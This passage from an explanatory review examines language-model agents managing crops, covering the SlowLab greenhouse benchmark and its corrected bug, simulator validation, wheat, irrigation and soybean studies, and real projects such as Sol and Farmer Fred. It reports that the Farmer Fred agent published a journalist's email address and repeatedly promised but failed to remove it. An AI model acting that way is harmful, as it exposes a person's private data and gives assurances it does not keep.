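|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.30 | −1.07 to +0.29 |
| MiMo | −0.34 | −1.88 to +0.49 |
| Optimiser | −0.72 | −1.71 to +0.18 |
| GLM | −0.76 | −1.61 to +0.11 |

The optimiser did plant two compartments halfway through the season, using forecasts from the sensor readings, and it gained nothing either. Ding and Feng suggest that a crop's final totals already contain most of what the next planting needs. If so, the agents missed an opportunity in principle by ignoring the sensors, but doing so made little difference to their results in this task.

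That finding probably doesn't carry over to a working greenhouse. A grower who sees that the air is too humid can open the windows and save the current crop. In *SlowLab*, an agent can only destroy the crop or change a later one, so most of the usual reasons for watching a greenhouse don't apply.

The models might also have collected good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. To test this, Ding and Feng gave the complete records of 64 campaigns to all three models and to the optimiser's recommendation step, and each chose a policy. None did significantly better on average than the method that had collected the records. The models did €0.40 to €0.64 worse, but these differences were not significant either.

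The optimiser's recommendations were €0.85 better on average, with a 95% interval from €0.26 to €1.74, but this result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The average also understates the possible benefit, because a quarter of the records came from the optimiser's own campaigns, where it repeated its earlier choice and gained nothing. On the models' records alone, the improvement was roughly €1.10, and it reached €1.67 for one of the models. Ding and Feng call the improvement a small fraction of the gap, but €1.67 is between 30% and 42% of it, depending on the model. With only 16 records per method, poor reading of the evidence could still explain part of the gap.

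Most of the gap must nevertheless have arisen earlier. The models began with worse policies and then chose trials that did not help them improve much. Ding and Feng also list planting time among the causes, but this explanation has the weakest support, because planting mid-season gave the optimiser no measurable benefit from the sensors.

### A software error in the first results

The published scores have been corrected. In the original run, the forecasting tool and the optimiser received the six set-points in a different order from the one used to train them, so values were matched to the wrong set-points. On development data, this raised the forecasting tool's error halfway through a crop from €5.80 to €12.60 per square metre.

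The error mostly lowered the optimiser's score. Only 26 of the 288 language-model campaigns with sensor access had received a faulty forecast, and their average scores barely changed when Ding and Feng reran the affected parts. The optimiser's rose from €31.10 to €33.62.

| Deficit to the optimiser (€/m²) | Original run | Corrected run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.09, significant | 5.60, significant |
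| MiMo | 2.05, significant | 4.71, significant |
| GLM | 1.43, not significant | 3.99, significant |

After the correction, the results also no longer pointed to reading as a weakness. All three models had originally done significantly worse when they reread the evidence than the methods that had collected it, but this difference disappeared. MiMo's improvement over its first recommendation was no longer significant either.

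Ding and Feng made the correction after seeing the first results, which weakens the value of preregistration. But the error was clear and had an obvious fix. They kept the models' prompts unchanged, reran the optimiser on the same sites and reported both sets of results. The optimiser beat the grower's setting by €1.76 before the correction and €4.28 after it, so the direction of the main result is more certain than its size.

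### How closely GreenLight matches a real greenhouse

*SlowLab* runs on GreenLight, an open-source simulator from Wageningen. Katzin, van Mourik and colleagues (2020) built it to predict how different lamps affect the climate and heating of a greenhouse. It simulates the flow of heat, water vapour and carbon dioxide between the air, plants, soil, heating pipes, screens, lamps and roof. For example, lamps warm the leaves by radiation and also heat the surrounding air, in proportions that depend on the type of lamp.

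As van Laatum and colleagues describe it, the simulator represents the greenhouse and crop by 28 changing quantities. At each step, it calculates their next values from their current values, eight control inputs, ten inputs that describe the weather, and 208 fixed parameters:

next state = f(current state, controls, weather, parameters)

*SlowLab* uses five-minute steps, so a year takes about 105,000 steps. The faster version that van Laatum and colleagues wrote for training controllers can calculate more than 1,800 steps a second, so it can simulate a year in about a minute.

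Katzin and colleagues tested GreenLight against measurements from two tomato compartments in Bleiswijk over 112 days, from October 2009 to February 2010. They gave the simulator the recorded weather and equipment settings and compared the indoor climate it predicted with the measured one. In a separate test, GreenLight's estimate of the heating needed was within 1% of the measured amount in one compartment and 12% in the other.

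Ding and Feng did a similar check before their study, using data from the second Wageningen challenge. They set limits for the acceptable error in advance, and GreenLight exceeded them on two of three measures. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Measure | Error in Katzin's two compartments | Limit set for *SlowLab* | Error in *SlowLab*'s check |
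|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.74 and 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.58 (failed) |
| Relative humidity (percentage points) | 5.52 and 8.50 | 8.50 | 9.98 (failed) |
| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 347 and 361 | 361 | 212 (passed) |

Each limit is exactly the larger of the two errors from the 2020 test. The check therefore tested whether the simulator would do at least as well in a new greenhouse as in the worse of the two original compartments. Matching that accuracy is harder in a new greenhouse, because Katzin and colleagues had adjusted several ventilation parameters to data from the original compartments. Still, an error of 2.6 °C is large when the permitted range for the day temperature is 8 °C. The carbon dioxide limit was also easy to meet, since 361 parts per million is about a third of the average concentration in the 2020 test.

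The evidence for the simulator has other gaps. The 2020 test covered climate and heating but not the harvest, which determines a crop's income in *SlowLab*. It also covered only autumn and winter, while *SlowLab* simulates a full year.

All the methods were tested in the same simulated greenhouse, so the failed check does not make the comparison unfair. An agent that is good at experiments should be able to learn the rules of an unrealistic greenhouse too. But the size of the gap between methods depends on those rules, as Ding and Feng found when they changed two of their assumptions.

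The study assumed that heat passes through the side walls to neighbouring spaces at a rate of 1 to 3 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference. When Ding and Feng raised this rate to 4 on 16 sites, the optimiser's lead over DeepSeek fell from €5.23 to €2.19, and its lead over GLM fell from €4.31 to €0.90. MiMo went from €3.04 behind the optimiser to €0.30 ahead. The 2020 test is little help in choosing the right value, because Katzin and colleagues ignored the walls between compartments, reasoning that both sides were about equally warm.

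The other assumption was the share of a tomato's weight that is not water. The simulator calculates dry weight, so a lower share means more kilograms to sell from the same growth. Changing it from 6% to 7% reduced the models' deficits to between €2.86 and €4.56, while 5% increased them to between €5.58 and €7.06. The optimiser stayed ahead in each case. Its advantage in *SlowLab* is therefore well established for the sites as simulated, but the euro amounts are not a reliable forecast for a real greenhouse.

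### Would stronger models do better?

There appear to be no published *SlowLab* results for stronger models. The three that Ding and Feng tested were cheap even by 2026 standards. Each campaign cost between 5 and 8 cents, and running the models for the entire study cost less than $19. In campaigns with sensor access, MiMo made about 12 formatting errors per campaign, compared with about one for each of the other models, so some of its difficulties were unrelated to managing a greenhouse.

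Other tests suggest that the choice of model could matter a great deal. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, Claude Opus 5 has a resolution rate of 30.0% and GLM 5.3, from the same family as one of *SlowLab*'s models, has a rate of 8.1%. However, those tasks are scientific workflows on a computer and don't require an agent to wait half a year for a crop to grow.

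The evidence on how well agents choose experiments is mixed. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested five language models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, on choosing genes to alter and molecules to test. The models made little use of earlier results and consistently did worse than Bayesian optimisation. These models are now old, but *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found a related weakness in much newer ones. It gave agents the records of real laboratory projects up to the moment of a decision and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met only about 41% of the grading criteria. Both were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one, which resembles the pattern in *SlowLab*. Agents often produced the missing knowledge after a one-sentence hint. Each agent attempted the 20 tasks only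 once, so the scores are imprecise.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned experiments to find out which of several mechanisms explained a chemical reaction, and identified the right one more often than a Bayesian optimisation baseline. A method that could simulate the reactions before choosing each experiment did better still. Choosing between explanations is a different task from finding the most profitable of very many greenhouse policies, but the result is a reason not to assume that optimisers will always do better.

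A direct test would be affordable, since repeating the 96 campaigns would cost roughly $460 to $760 even with a model that cost a hundred times as much per campaign. Ding and Feng have released the code but kept the details of the 48 test sites secret, so that stronger agents can be tested on the same sites without having seen them before.

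## Simulated seasons of wheat, irrigated crops and soybeans

An agent in *SlowLab* cannot change the set-points of a crop once it is growing. Field crops allow more intervention, because a farmer can decide every day whether to water or fertilise. Three studies from 2026 tested language-model agents on such decisions. One agent managed a wheat field for 241 simulated days, another irrigated potatoes, maize and sunflowers, and the third study covered everything on a soybean farm up to the harvest. Each study reports a large improvement over some alternative, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how good that alternative was.

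### WOFOSTGym

The wheat study used the simulator from *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025), which was built for training RL controllers to manage crops. It is based on WOFOST, a crop growth model from 1989. Each simulated day, the temperature moves the crop through its stages of development. Light, temperature and carbon dioxide determine how much the crop could grow, and shortages of water, nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium reduce that growth. The stage of development determines how the plant divides its new growth among roots, stems, leaves and grain.

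Fertiliser first lies on the soil surface, then moves into the soil below, and then into the roots. If too much collects on the surface, the simulated plant puts more of its growth into stems and leaves and less into grain. A controller can therefore lose yield by applying too much fertiliser as well as too little.

The simulator tracks 210 variables, 203 for the crop and soil and seven for the weather. An agent sees only some of them, because a farmer could not measure them all. Which variables it sees matters even for trained controllers. Solow and colleagues trained RL controllers to grow potatoes, with a heavy penalty whenever rain or irrigation washed fertiliser off the field. Controllers that could see both the rainfall and the fertiliser on the surface did best, but even they did not avoid runoff completely.

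Simulating a maize season takes about a third of a second, which makes RL practical. The RL controllers clearly beat a schedule that alternated nitrogen and water every two weeks in wheat, but they did not match a fixed schedule in jujube, a fruit tree that they managed for three years. Solow and colleagues took the parameters for their 25 crops from field data, but they advise caution in applying anything learned in the simulator to a real field.

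### A wheat agent without training

Kaushik and colleagues tested their agent "zero-shot", meaning that it had no training for the task. The language model in all four of its roles was GPT-5.6 Luna. Each day, the agent went through the following steps:

1. Six small programs reported on 15 measurements of the weather, soil and crop. None of them contained a language model, so they could not invent a reading.
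2. The manager, a language model, combined the six reports into one summary.
3. The decision agent, also a language model, chose to do nothing or to apply one of four amounts of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium or water.
4. The revision agent checked the amount and could raise or lower it.
5. A conventional program blocked invalid amounts and badly formatted replies, and another carried out the action.
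6. The reflection agent judged the result and sent separate advice to the manager, the decision agent and the revision agent.

Over the season, the four language-model roles processed 23.82 million tokens, about 25,000 per call.

Kaushik and colleagues divided the work this way to limit the damage from hallucinations, such as a nutrient shortage that the measurements don't support. However, the revision agent is not allowed to replace an application with no action or with a different input. If the decision agent fertilises a field that needs nothing, the revision agent can only reduce the dose.

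The reflection step is meant to let the agent learn during the season. In one example, applying potassium raised the amount available in the soil from 0.138 to 1.284 kg per hectare. The reflection agent noted the rise, and the decision agent then applied a little nitrogen instead of more potassium. Such feedback quickly confirms that the potassium reached the soil, but it doesn't show how much grain the potassium will add months later. Kaushik and colleagues report no run without the reflection agent, so its contribution to the harvest is unknown.

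The agent ran at two sites. One was near South Dakota and used weather from 2000. The other had coordinates in southern Belgium, weather from 1984 and a different soil. An RL controller trained only at the South Dakota site managed the same two seasons.

| Site | Method | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Phosphorus (kg/ha) | Potassium (kg/ha) | Irrigation (cm) | Grain (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Language-model agent | 68 | 12 | 72 | 21 | 4,152 |
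| South Dakota | RL controller | 554 | 142 | 258 | 141 | 5,976 |
| Belgium | Language-model agent | 98 | 16 | 100 | 28.5 | 6,519 |
| Belgium | RL controller | 632 | 170 | 360 | 113 | 110 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the agent was competitive with the RL controller at the controller's training site and adapted much better to a new site. They also stress that the agent used less than 28% as much of every input.

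### How strong was the RL controller?

At the South Dakota site, the agent harvested 31% less grain than the RL controller, a gap that is hard to call competitive. But the controller's extra 1,824 kg of grain per hectare required 802 kg more fertiliser nutrients and 1.2 metres more water, a return of only 2.3 kg of wheat for each extra kilogram of nutrients. Given the cost of the extra fertiliser and water, a farmer would probably have made more money from the agent's smaller harvest.

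The controller's extravagance probably came from its reward. WOFOSTGym by default rewards yield, and charging for fertiliser and water is optional. The simulator's documentation, Intelligent Reliable Autonomous Systems' *Reward Wrappers*, gives an example of a daily reward with such a charge:

reward = current weight of the grain − cost × (fertiliser + water applied)

Kaushik and colleagues used the simulator's reward function and mention no charge for water or nutrients. Without such a charge, the reward gives a controller no incentive to use less. The controller could make one application a day, of at most 8 kg of a nutrient or 2 cm of water, so the totals for South Dakota required at least 192 applications in 241 days.

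RL controllers can use little fertiliser and water if the reward encourages it. Solow and colleagues trained one to grow barley under strict limits on both. It averaged 4,376 kg per hectare with about 17 kg of nitrogen and 3 cm of water, and it never exceeded the limits in 15 test seasons. Barley is a different crop and the sites may differ, but the result makes it unlikely that RL needs 554 kg of nitrogen to grow a good cereal crop. The agent's savings over the wheat controller are therefore weak evidence that language models use resources better than RL controllers do.

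The paper also compares cumulative rewards. In South Dakota, the agent scored 216,390 and the controller 340,724. In Belgium, the agent scored 453,956 and the controller 4,798. These figures add little information beyond the yields. If the reward counts the weight of the grain again every day, as in the documentation's example, a large harvest almost guarantees a large cumulative reward. The published totals fit this explanation, since each is between 44 and 70 times the final yield.

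Overfitting explains the collapse in Belgium, meaning that the controller had learned details of its training conditions that don't hold elsewhere. It trained on more than 4,000 repetitions of one season, with the same soil and the same weather, and one of its 15 measurements was the number of days since the start. It could therefore do well by learning which action suited each date in that year, without learning how to respond to dry soil or a plant short of nutrients.

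To prevent this, Solow and colleagues let controllers in WOFOSTGym train with small random changes to the crop model, on several crops and soils at once, or on many years of historical weather. Kaushik and colleagues trained their controller on one site and one year. In Belgium it applied 1,162 kg of fertiliser per hectare, even more than in South Dakota, so the simulator's penalty for excess fertiliser on the surface may have contributed to the failure.

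The change of site was also a shift only for the RL controller. The language-model agent had not trained in South Dakota, and its feedback lasted for a single season, so it had nothing to unlearn in Belgium. Its yield was 57% higher there, but the site may have been better for wheat. Intelligent Reliable Autonomous Systems' *Available Environments* describes a WOFOSTGym setting that simulates growth without a shortage of water or nutrients, which gives the highest yield a site could produce. Dividing the agent's yield at each site by that site's maximum would show whether it managed the Belgian field better than the American one. A test of adaptation would need a mid-season change that the agent has to notice, such as a drought or a failed sensor.

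An RL controller trained in Belgium, or on many sites and years, would be a more informative comparison. The original took less than three hours to train, so this would take little time. The agent would still have the advantage of needing no training seasons, because training a controller in a simulator builds the simulator's errors into it.

Kaushik and colleagues also plot results for the untreated field and the fixed schedule, but they base their conclusions on the RL controller. The fixed schedule is a weak baseline because it applied only 48 kg of fertiliser and 2 cm of water at both sites. The agent applied at least three times as much fertiliser and ten times as much water, so any advantage over the schedule could come from larger amounts rather than better timing. WOFOSTGym includes ten ready-made policies, including one that irrigates whenever soil moisture falls below a chosen level.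 Such a rule would have been a harder test because, like the agent, it responds to the state of the field.

Finally, each yield is a single value without an interval. A language model may decide differently when it repeats a season, and the weather changes from year to year. Across its 15 seasons, the barley controller's yields had a standard deviation of 805 kg per hectare, almost a fifth of the average. The gap in Belgium is far too large for such variation to explain, but in South Dakota, where the agent achieved 69% of the controller's yield, the result could be quite different in another year. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), which uses a small language model to advise on growing maize, is better designed in this respect because it covers 11 consecutive monsoon seasons in each of two South Asian regions, one irrigated and one rain-fed. It compares the advice with locally recommended practices.

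### Mímir's two kinds of repair

Mímir, the irrigation system by Liu and colleagues, decides once a day how much water to apply. It relies on a simple model that treats the soil around the roots as a bucket:

water tomorrow = water today + rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage

Evapotranspiration is the water that the soil and plants lose to the air. Drainage is whatever exceeds field capacity, the most water the soil can hold against gravity. The same model sets a limit on irrigation:

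maximum irrigation = field capacity − water today − expected useful rain

If the result is negative, the limit is zero. The language model cannot raise this limit or change any of the soil parameters.

Liu and colleagues describe a system that corrects mistakes on two timescales. On the faster one, within a single decision, the language model proposes an irrigation amount, the soil model calculates what would happen over the next 24 hours, and the language model may revise its proposal. After at most three rounds, a conventional program tests several amounts close to the proposal, along with no irrigation and a full refill. It chooses the amount that breaks the fewest physical limits or, in a tie, the one with the lowest predicted cost.

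The slow repair takes place between seasons. If the same mistake recurs often enough, such as overreacting to an uncertain forecast, the system adds a general principle to its notes, covering when the problem occurs, what to do instead and any exceptions. The model receives this principle in later calls. Otherwise, the notes stay the same. The notes can influence what the model proposes but not how the program chooses.

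In the paper's example of the fast repair, the soil holds 19.7 mm of water. Its field capacity is 71.8 mm, and its wilting point, at which plants can no longer draw water, is 10.5 mm. The crop loses 3.8 mm a day and no rain is forecast. The language model first proposes 8 mm of irrigation, then 4 mm, and finally none, because the soil will stay above the wilting point tomorrow without any.

This example shows the weakness of looking only one day ahead. Only 15% of the water available to the plants is left, and losing 3.8 mm a day, the soil would reach the wilting point on the third day. Crops usually suffer well before that, so a common rule is to refill the soil once half of the available water is gone. One reason given in the checking step for reducing the 8 mm is a greater risk of drainage, but the soil would still be almost 48 mm below field capacity, so the bucket model predicts no drainage.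 Liu and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and the system could still irrigate the next day.

### What the irrigation results show

Liu and colleagues tested Mímir on records of potatoes in Michigan and maize in Texas and Colorado, and looked separately at nine seasons of sunflowers in Colorado. The records cover about 19 crop-years in total. For the main comparison, they used the first 60% of each sequence for calibration and training and the rest for testing. They scored each controller by a cost that combines four quantities:

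cost = w₁ × irrigation + w₂ × water stress + w₃ × runoff + w₄ × leaching

Water stress measures how far and for how long soil moisture falls below a set level. Leaching is water that drains below the roots. The weights w₁ to w₄ are the same for all controllers and sites.

| Controller | How it decides | Cost | Irrigation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mímir | Language model, soil model and search program | 100.94 | 2.58 |
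| MAD-50 | Refills the soil when half the available water has gone | 134.33 | 10.58 |
| ET-Replace | Replaces the water lost since the last irrigation | 440.74 | 12.70 |
| Historical schedule | Repeats the irrigation in the records | 790.51 | 5.32 |
| DRLIC | Reinforcement learning | 924.47 | 0.35 |

Mímir had the lowest cost and used about 51% less water than the historical schedule. Compared with MAD-50, a simple rule that was its closest competitor, Mímir had a 25% lower cost and used a quarter as much water.

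The RL controller is again a weak baseline. DRLIC hardly irrigated at all and let the soil dry out, whereas the wheat controller applied huge amounts of water and fertiliser. Neither study therefore compares a language-model agent with an RL controller that behaves sensibly under the test conditions.

To find out which parts of Mímir mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Cost with it | Cost without it |
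|---|---|---|
| Notes from earlier seasons | 103.0 | 157.5 |
| Revision of the proposal | 109.1 | 180.5 |
| Limits on the final action | 147.2 | 259.9 |
| Soil-water simulation | 149.5 | 730.5 |

The four effects all point in the same direction, but they can't be ranked reliably because each test used a different part of the data. Without the soil simulation, the system applied 0.45 mm of water instead of 3.29 mm, and its cost rose almost fivefold. It apparently saved water because it no longer accounted for the stress that using less would cause.

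None of these tests removed the language model. Liu and colleagues describe a controller that could allow such a test, using the same soil model to search for the lowest-cost amount of water without a language model, but they report no score for it. They acknowledge that the study does not show that irrigation needs a language model or that Mímir would beat the best conventional optimiser. In an early run, a language model deciding without this support applied more than 20 mm of water. They scored that run differently, so its cost can't be compared with the others.

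Changing the language model made little difference. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had an average cost of 96 (standard deviation 12), and one with 8 billion had an average of 104 (standard deviation 18). Versions with 32 and 70 billion parameters performed in a similar range, as did models from four other families. A small, cheap model may be good enough for this job, or the soil model and the search program may determine most of the result and leave little for a better language model to improve. The missing run without a language model would help to decide between these explanations. The tests also provide little evidence of how a leading model would perform if it had more authority.

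The evidence on learning over several years is mixed. The notes reduced the cost in the test above, but the cost did not fall steadily over the nine sunflower seasons. It was highest in the fifth, at 272, and lower in later seasons. Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence that the system keeps working over many seasons and don't claim that it improves every year.

### Judging decisions after the season is over

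Liu and colleagues tested Mímir with a retrospective evaluator rather than by irrigating a field. The evaluator takes the recorded weather of a past season and calculates how the soil would have responded to different irrigation. Every controller is tested under the same rain and heat, no crop is put at risk, and a test of many years takes little time. The researchers also prevented the controllers from using information from after the day of each decision.

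The records describe only what happened under the irrigation the field actually received. Suppose the farm applied 20 mm on 1 July and the agent applies nothing. From then on, the measured soil moisture no longer describes the agent's field, so the evaluation still uses real weather but has to take every later soil moisture value from the soil model. An error in that model can grow over the season because there are no measurements to correct it.

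The cost function measures dry soil but not the grain or potato harvest, so the 51% saving doesn't mean that a farm could halve its irrigation and sell the same crop. The ranking also depends on the function's four weights. A high weight on water favours controllers that let the soil dry, while a high weight on stress favours those that irrigate generously. Liu and colleagues do not publish the weights, so nobody else can check how much the ranking would change with different ones.

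The historical schedule's score of 790.51 is a reason for caution, because it is not far below that of DRLIC, which applied almost no water. If the scores are accurate, irrigation on these farms was only slightly better than leaving the crops to the rain. That is hard to believe of maize in a dry part of Texas, and it may mean that the soil model or the weights don't suit these fields. The records may also explain part of the result, because the Colorado maize comes from limited-irrigation experiments in which researchers deliberately kept some crops short of water. A controller that beats such a schedule may not do better than a farmer who wants a good harvest.

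The amounts of water are also puzzling, because the paper defines them as totals but they are almost certainly too small to be totals for a season. In the paper's own example, the crop loses more than Mímir's 2.58 mm in one day and more than the historical schedule's 5.32 mm in two days. The relative saving may still be correct within the evaluation, but converting it into litres per hectare would be unwise.

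A field trial could settle most of these questions by randomly assigning plots to irrigation by Mímir or MAD-50 and weighing the harvest from each group.

### Expert knowledge on a soybean farm

Kaushik et al. and Liu et al. each tested one design on a narrow set of decisions. *Full-Season Agent Evaluation in Soybean Farm Operations under Real-World Agricultural Process Dynamics*, a preliminary study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers a broader range of farm work. Its test environment is built from the models, sensors, machinery procedures and past records that a soybean research farm uses for its own management. The tasks should therefore be more realistic than those in a general crop simulator, although testing an agent in this environment still differs from having it run the farm.

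The researchers tested nine ways of combining an agent with a controller, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level consisted of single tasks, the next of chains of tasks in which one result affected the next, and the hardest of the full season up to harvest. They used the yield from human experts' decisions as the standard.

Expert knowledge made the largest difference in the long runs. Without it, agents that managed the full season had a yield 34% below the yield from human experts' decisions. When the agents received context from human experts, the shortfall was 7%, which is a yield 41% higher than without the context.

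The comparison shows that the agents could use good advice over a whole season. But human experts supplied both the advice and the standard against which the agents were judged. If the context contained much of what the experts would have decided, the improvement partly measures how closely the agents followed instructions. In *SlowLab*, too, much of the optimiser's lead came from knowledge that Ding and Feng had supplied.

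The researchers also replaced the human experts with a language model specialised in agriculture. Its guidance recovered some of the lost yield, but less than the human experts' context did. A farm without an agronomist could still consult such a model. The human experts may have contributed something the model lacked, perhaps knowledge of this particular farm.

Controllers can also learn by imitating an expert. Solow and colleagues recorded 100 seasons managed by their barley controller and used them to train three others, each with a different method. The simplest method, which copies the expert's action in each situation, produced about the same yield as the expert but sometimes exceeded the limits on fertiliser and water. The other two methods are designed to infer the expert's goal, and their yields were 32% and 40% lower.

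### Correct procedure and yield

The soybean study measured both how much an agent harvested and whether it carried out the whole procedure correctly. Both results worsened as the tasks got longer. The procedural mistakes may have caused the smaller harvests, but longer tasks could also have worsened each result independently. An agent could follow every step correctly but still choose the wrong planting date.

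Even an agent that is equally reliable at every step is also less likely to complete a longer procedure without a mistake, just as a small daily chance of a fatal fault makes a long run unlikely to succeed.

Some mistakes reduce a crop's yield much more than others. Watering a day late may have almost no effect, while missing the right time to plant or harvest can lose a large part of the yield. An agent that makes ten small errors may therefore harvest more soybeans than an agent that makes one serious error, even though both fail a test that requires a perfect procedure. To find out how much correct procedure matters for yield, researchers would have to compare runs of the same length and record which steps went wrong in each.

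## Language models in charge of real plants

The wheat, irrigation and soybean agents made their decisions in simulators or against past records. Since late 2025, a few hobbyists and small companies have put language models in charge of living plants. Most grew a single plant or plot and had nothing to compare it with, unlike the Wageningen trials, which had a growers' compartment for comparison. A plant's survival shows that the model avoided fatal mistakes. It is harder to tell what the model added, because indoor growers have long kept tomatoes alive with a light timer, a thermostat and a pump.

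### A tomato plant called Sol

The best known of these plants is Sol, a tomato that Martin DeVido, a web developer in Boise, Idaho, grew in an indoor tent controlled by Claude, Anthropic's language model. DeVido's rule was not to water the plant, switch on its light or intervene in any other way. The most detailed account is *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, an unofficial web page that compiles the project's posts and sensor data.

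The harness ran Claude every 15 to 30 minutes, or between 4,800 and 9,600 times in 100 days. Each time, Claude read the air's temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, the soil's moisture, and the temperature difference between the air and the leaves. It could also view the plant through a camera. It then decided which of six devices to run: a grow light, a heat mat, a circulation fan, an exhaust fan, a humidifier and a water pump. Dries Buytaert's *Claude is growing a tomato plant* describes one check in which Claude compared two soil probes and gave the plant, Sol, 200 ml of water. By the end of the run, Sol was getting 2.2 litres a day.

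In *CLAUDE + SOL*, DeVido (@d33v33d0) explains that he built his own harness because the accumulated readings and decisions would have exceeded the model's context window within days. One of its two memory layers handled the current check, and the other condensed older records into summaries, partly during a periodic two-hour "sleep". Sol's survival is weak evidence that this design worked well, because much of the job needed little memory. For example, the agent could use a soil probe to check whether the soil was dry without remembering when it had last watered the plant.

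The run began on 24 November 2025. The seed sprouted in the second week, the first flowers opened after day 50, and a green tomato appeared between days 60 and 69. By day 100 Sol had six to eight ripe tomatoes, each 5 to 8 cm across. The experiment ended at 11:39 pm on 4 March 2026, when Claude switched off all the devices. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* describes DeVido as planting seedlings in his project, which casts some doubt on whether the run started from seed. If Sol was already a seedling on day 0, the hardest weeks for a young plant were over before Claude took charge.

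### The failure on day 34

On day 34 a software error crashed the Arduino, the small circuit board that operated the equipment, and Claude went offline too. According to *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, when Claude started running again at midday, the tent was dark, all the equipment was off and the leaves were drooping. Claude turned on the light, the heat mat and the fan, gave the plant emergency water, and watched through the camera as the leaves recovered.

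Claude was offline during the failure and could not have detected it, although press reports credited it with fast detection. Vedhathiri, in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*, wrote on day 38 that Claude noticed the problem as quickly as possible and stabilised the plant within minutes. MDZ's *La inteligencia artificial que cultiva tomates* added that it did so at three in the morning, without any human intervention. The recovery took minutes only if measured from when Claude came back online. Claude mentioned 14 hours of darkness in its closing journal, though part of that may have been the plant's normal night.

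*Sol, the tomato grown by an AI* does not explain who or what restarted the system. It reports zero human interventions "in daily care", which could exclude repairs. If DeVido restarted the Arduino, that was an intervention, and probably the one that saved the plant. The page also quotes a line from Claude's closing thread about having had 13 minutes to save a life, but this number is better read as storytelling, because nobody measured how long Sol would have lasted.

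MDZ also claimed that the project ran "sin errores" (without errors), though it described the hardware failure itself. It reported that the experiment was still going after 100 days, as did HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement*, which cites MDZ. In fact, Claude had switched everything off on day 100.

The experiment was not an Anthropic project either, although MDZ called it one. According to Core Memory, DeVido had the idea at home during a rainy Boise winter, and he already had his own startup, Autoncorp. Semafor reports that he paid for the work with proceeds from a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that fans had created after Sol became popular. The coin reached a market value of $1 million. DeVido had attended an Anthropic developer event, and Anthropic made the model, but there is no sign that the company designed, ran or funded the experiment.

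### What simple equipment could have done

Growers can buy a cheap automatic control for each of Sol's six devices:

| Device | Simple alternative |
|---|---|
| Grow light | Plug-in timer |
| Heat mat | Thermostat |
| Circulation fan | Timer, or leaving it on |
| Exhaust fan and humidifier | Switch that responds to humidity |
| Water pump | Switch that responds to soil moisture |

These controls would also have adapted to some extent. A larger plant dries the soil sooner, so a moisture switch would have given Sol more water as it grew, as Claude did. On day 34, a plug-in timer would probably have done better than Claude because it would have turned the light on as usual, without depending on an Arduino or a language model.

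The camera is the main part of the system that a timer and a thermostat cannot replace. A language model can recognise drooping leaves or an unfamiliar spot in an image and look for a cause. In the check that Buytaert quotes, however, the image only showed that the plant looked healthy. Sol also grew in a sheltered tent, where pests and bad weather were unlikely to test this ability.

A second tent with the same kind of plant, run by the simple controls in the table, would have been an inexpensive test, although several plants in each tent would be better. DeVido's next experiment has a control, but it tests the effect of carbon dioxide. According to a post on OKX, apparently by DeVido, four pods each hold one tomato plant. Three receive extra carbon dioxide on different schedules, and the fourth receives none. An AI "technician" runs each pod, including the control, and another AI combines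 their reports, so the comparison can't show whether AI management helps. It can't show much about carbon dioxide either, because each treatment has only one plant, and two tomato plants often differ under identical treatment.

The post describes the trial as a pilot to find out what breaks before a larger trial with 12 tents. Its author says the pods operate on their own and he only has to monitor them and fix the edge cases, which is human work that the phrase "no human backup" leaves out.

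### Farmer Fred

Farmer Fred, an agent based on Claude Code, was supposed to get sweet corn grown and sell it at the Union Square Greenmarket in New York by 2 August 2026. It has no pumps or heaters, and was meant to do this by persuading and coordinating people. The entrepreneur Seth Goldstein started it on 22 January 2026, after the investor Fred Wilson argued that AI could write code but could not affect the physical world. For *Can AI Grow Corn?*, Xu (2026) corresponded with the agent and followed its progress into spring.

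By then the agent had emailed landowners, farmers and research institutes, completed more than a hundred routine checks and spent $12.99 on a web domain. A research institute in Zimbabwe had declined to take part. Talks with three family farms near Ames, Iowa, and two larger operations in the same county had not led to an agreement. The project still got seeds into the ground after a month of concern about the weather.

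The team behind the agent makes it hard to say who achieved this. Besides Goldstein, it includes Joseph Nelson, who runs a computer vision company in Des Moines, and his nephew Dan Nelson, who works the family's farm in Iowa. The project's website describes Farmer Fred as fully autonomous, but the agent's emails to Xu named the three men as the real authorities, and Goldstein and Joseph Nelson received a copy of each message. A potential adviser who heard the agent's recommendation for treating the soil wanted Goldstein to phone and confirm it.

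The agent was also unreliable on a simple task that didn't require a farmer. It published Xu's email address on the project's website and promised three times to remove it, but left traces of it there. An agent that coordinates a harvest has to keep many such promises. For example, it must have a truck at the farm on the right morning, because sweet corn goes stale while it waits.

There is no confirmed report that the corn reached the market. The timetable was tight. The variety takes 80 days to mature, so seeds planted after 14 May would not have been ready by 2 August, even with no time allowed for transport to New York.

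The fairer comparison for this project would be Goldstein making the phone calls himself, or Dan Nelson planting an extra row of corn without an agent asking him to, not a timer and a thermostat. By spring, Farmer Fred had shown at most that an agent can keep up a correspondence about a farm for several months. Even a sale in August would not have shown how much of the result came from the agent and how much from a team that included a farmer.

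### Hobby projects

Gerd Nicolay's tomato farm used more models than Sol. *An Interactive Tomato Farm Overseen By AI* (Bos, 2026) describes how Nicolay added automatic lighting, watering and data logging to an ordinary potted tomato plant, then put a "council" of four language models in charge. The models discuss the camera images and sensor readings and decide what to do. Visitors to the website can suggest actions to the council.

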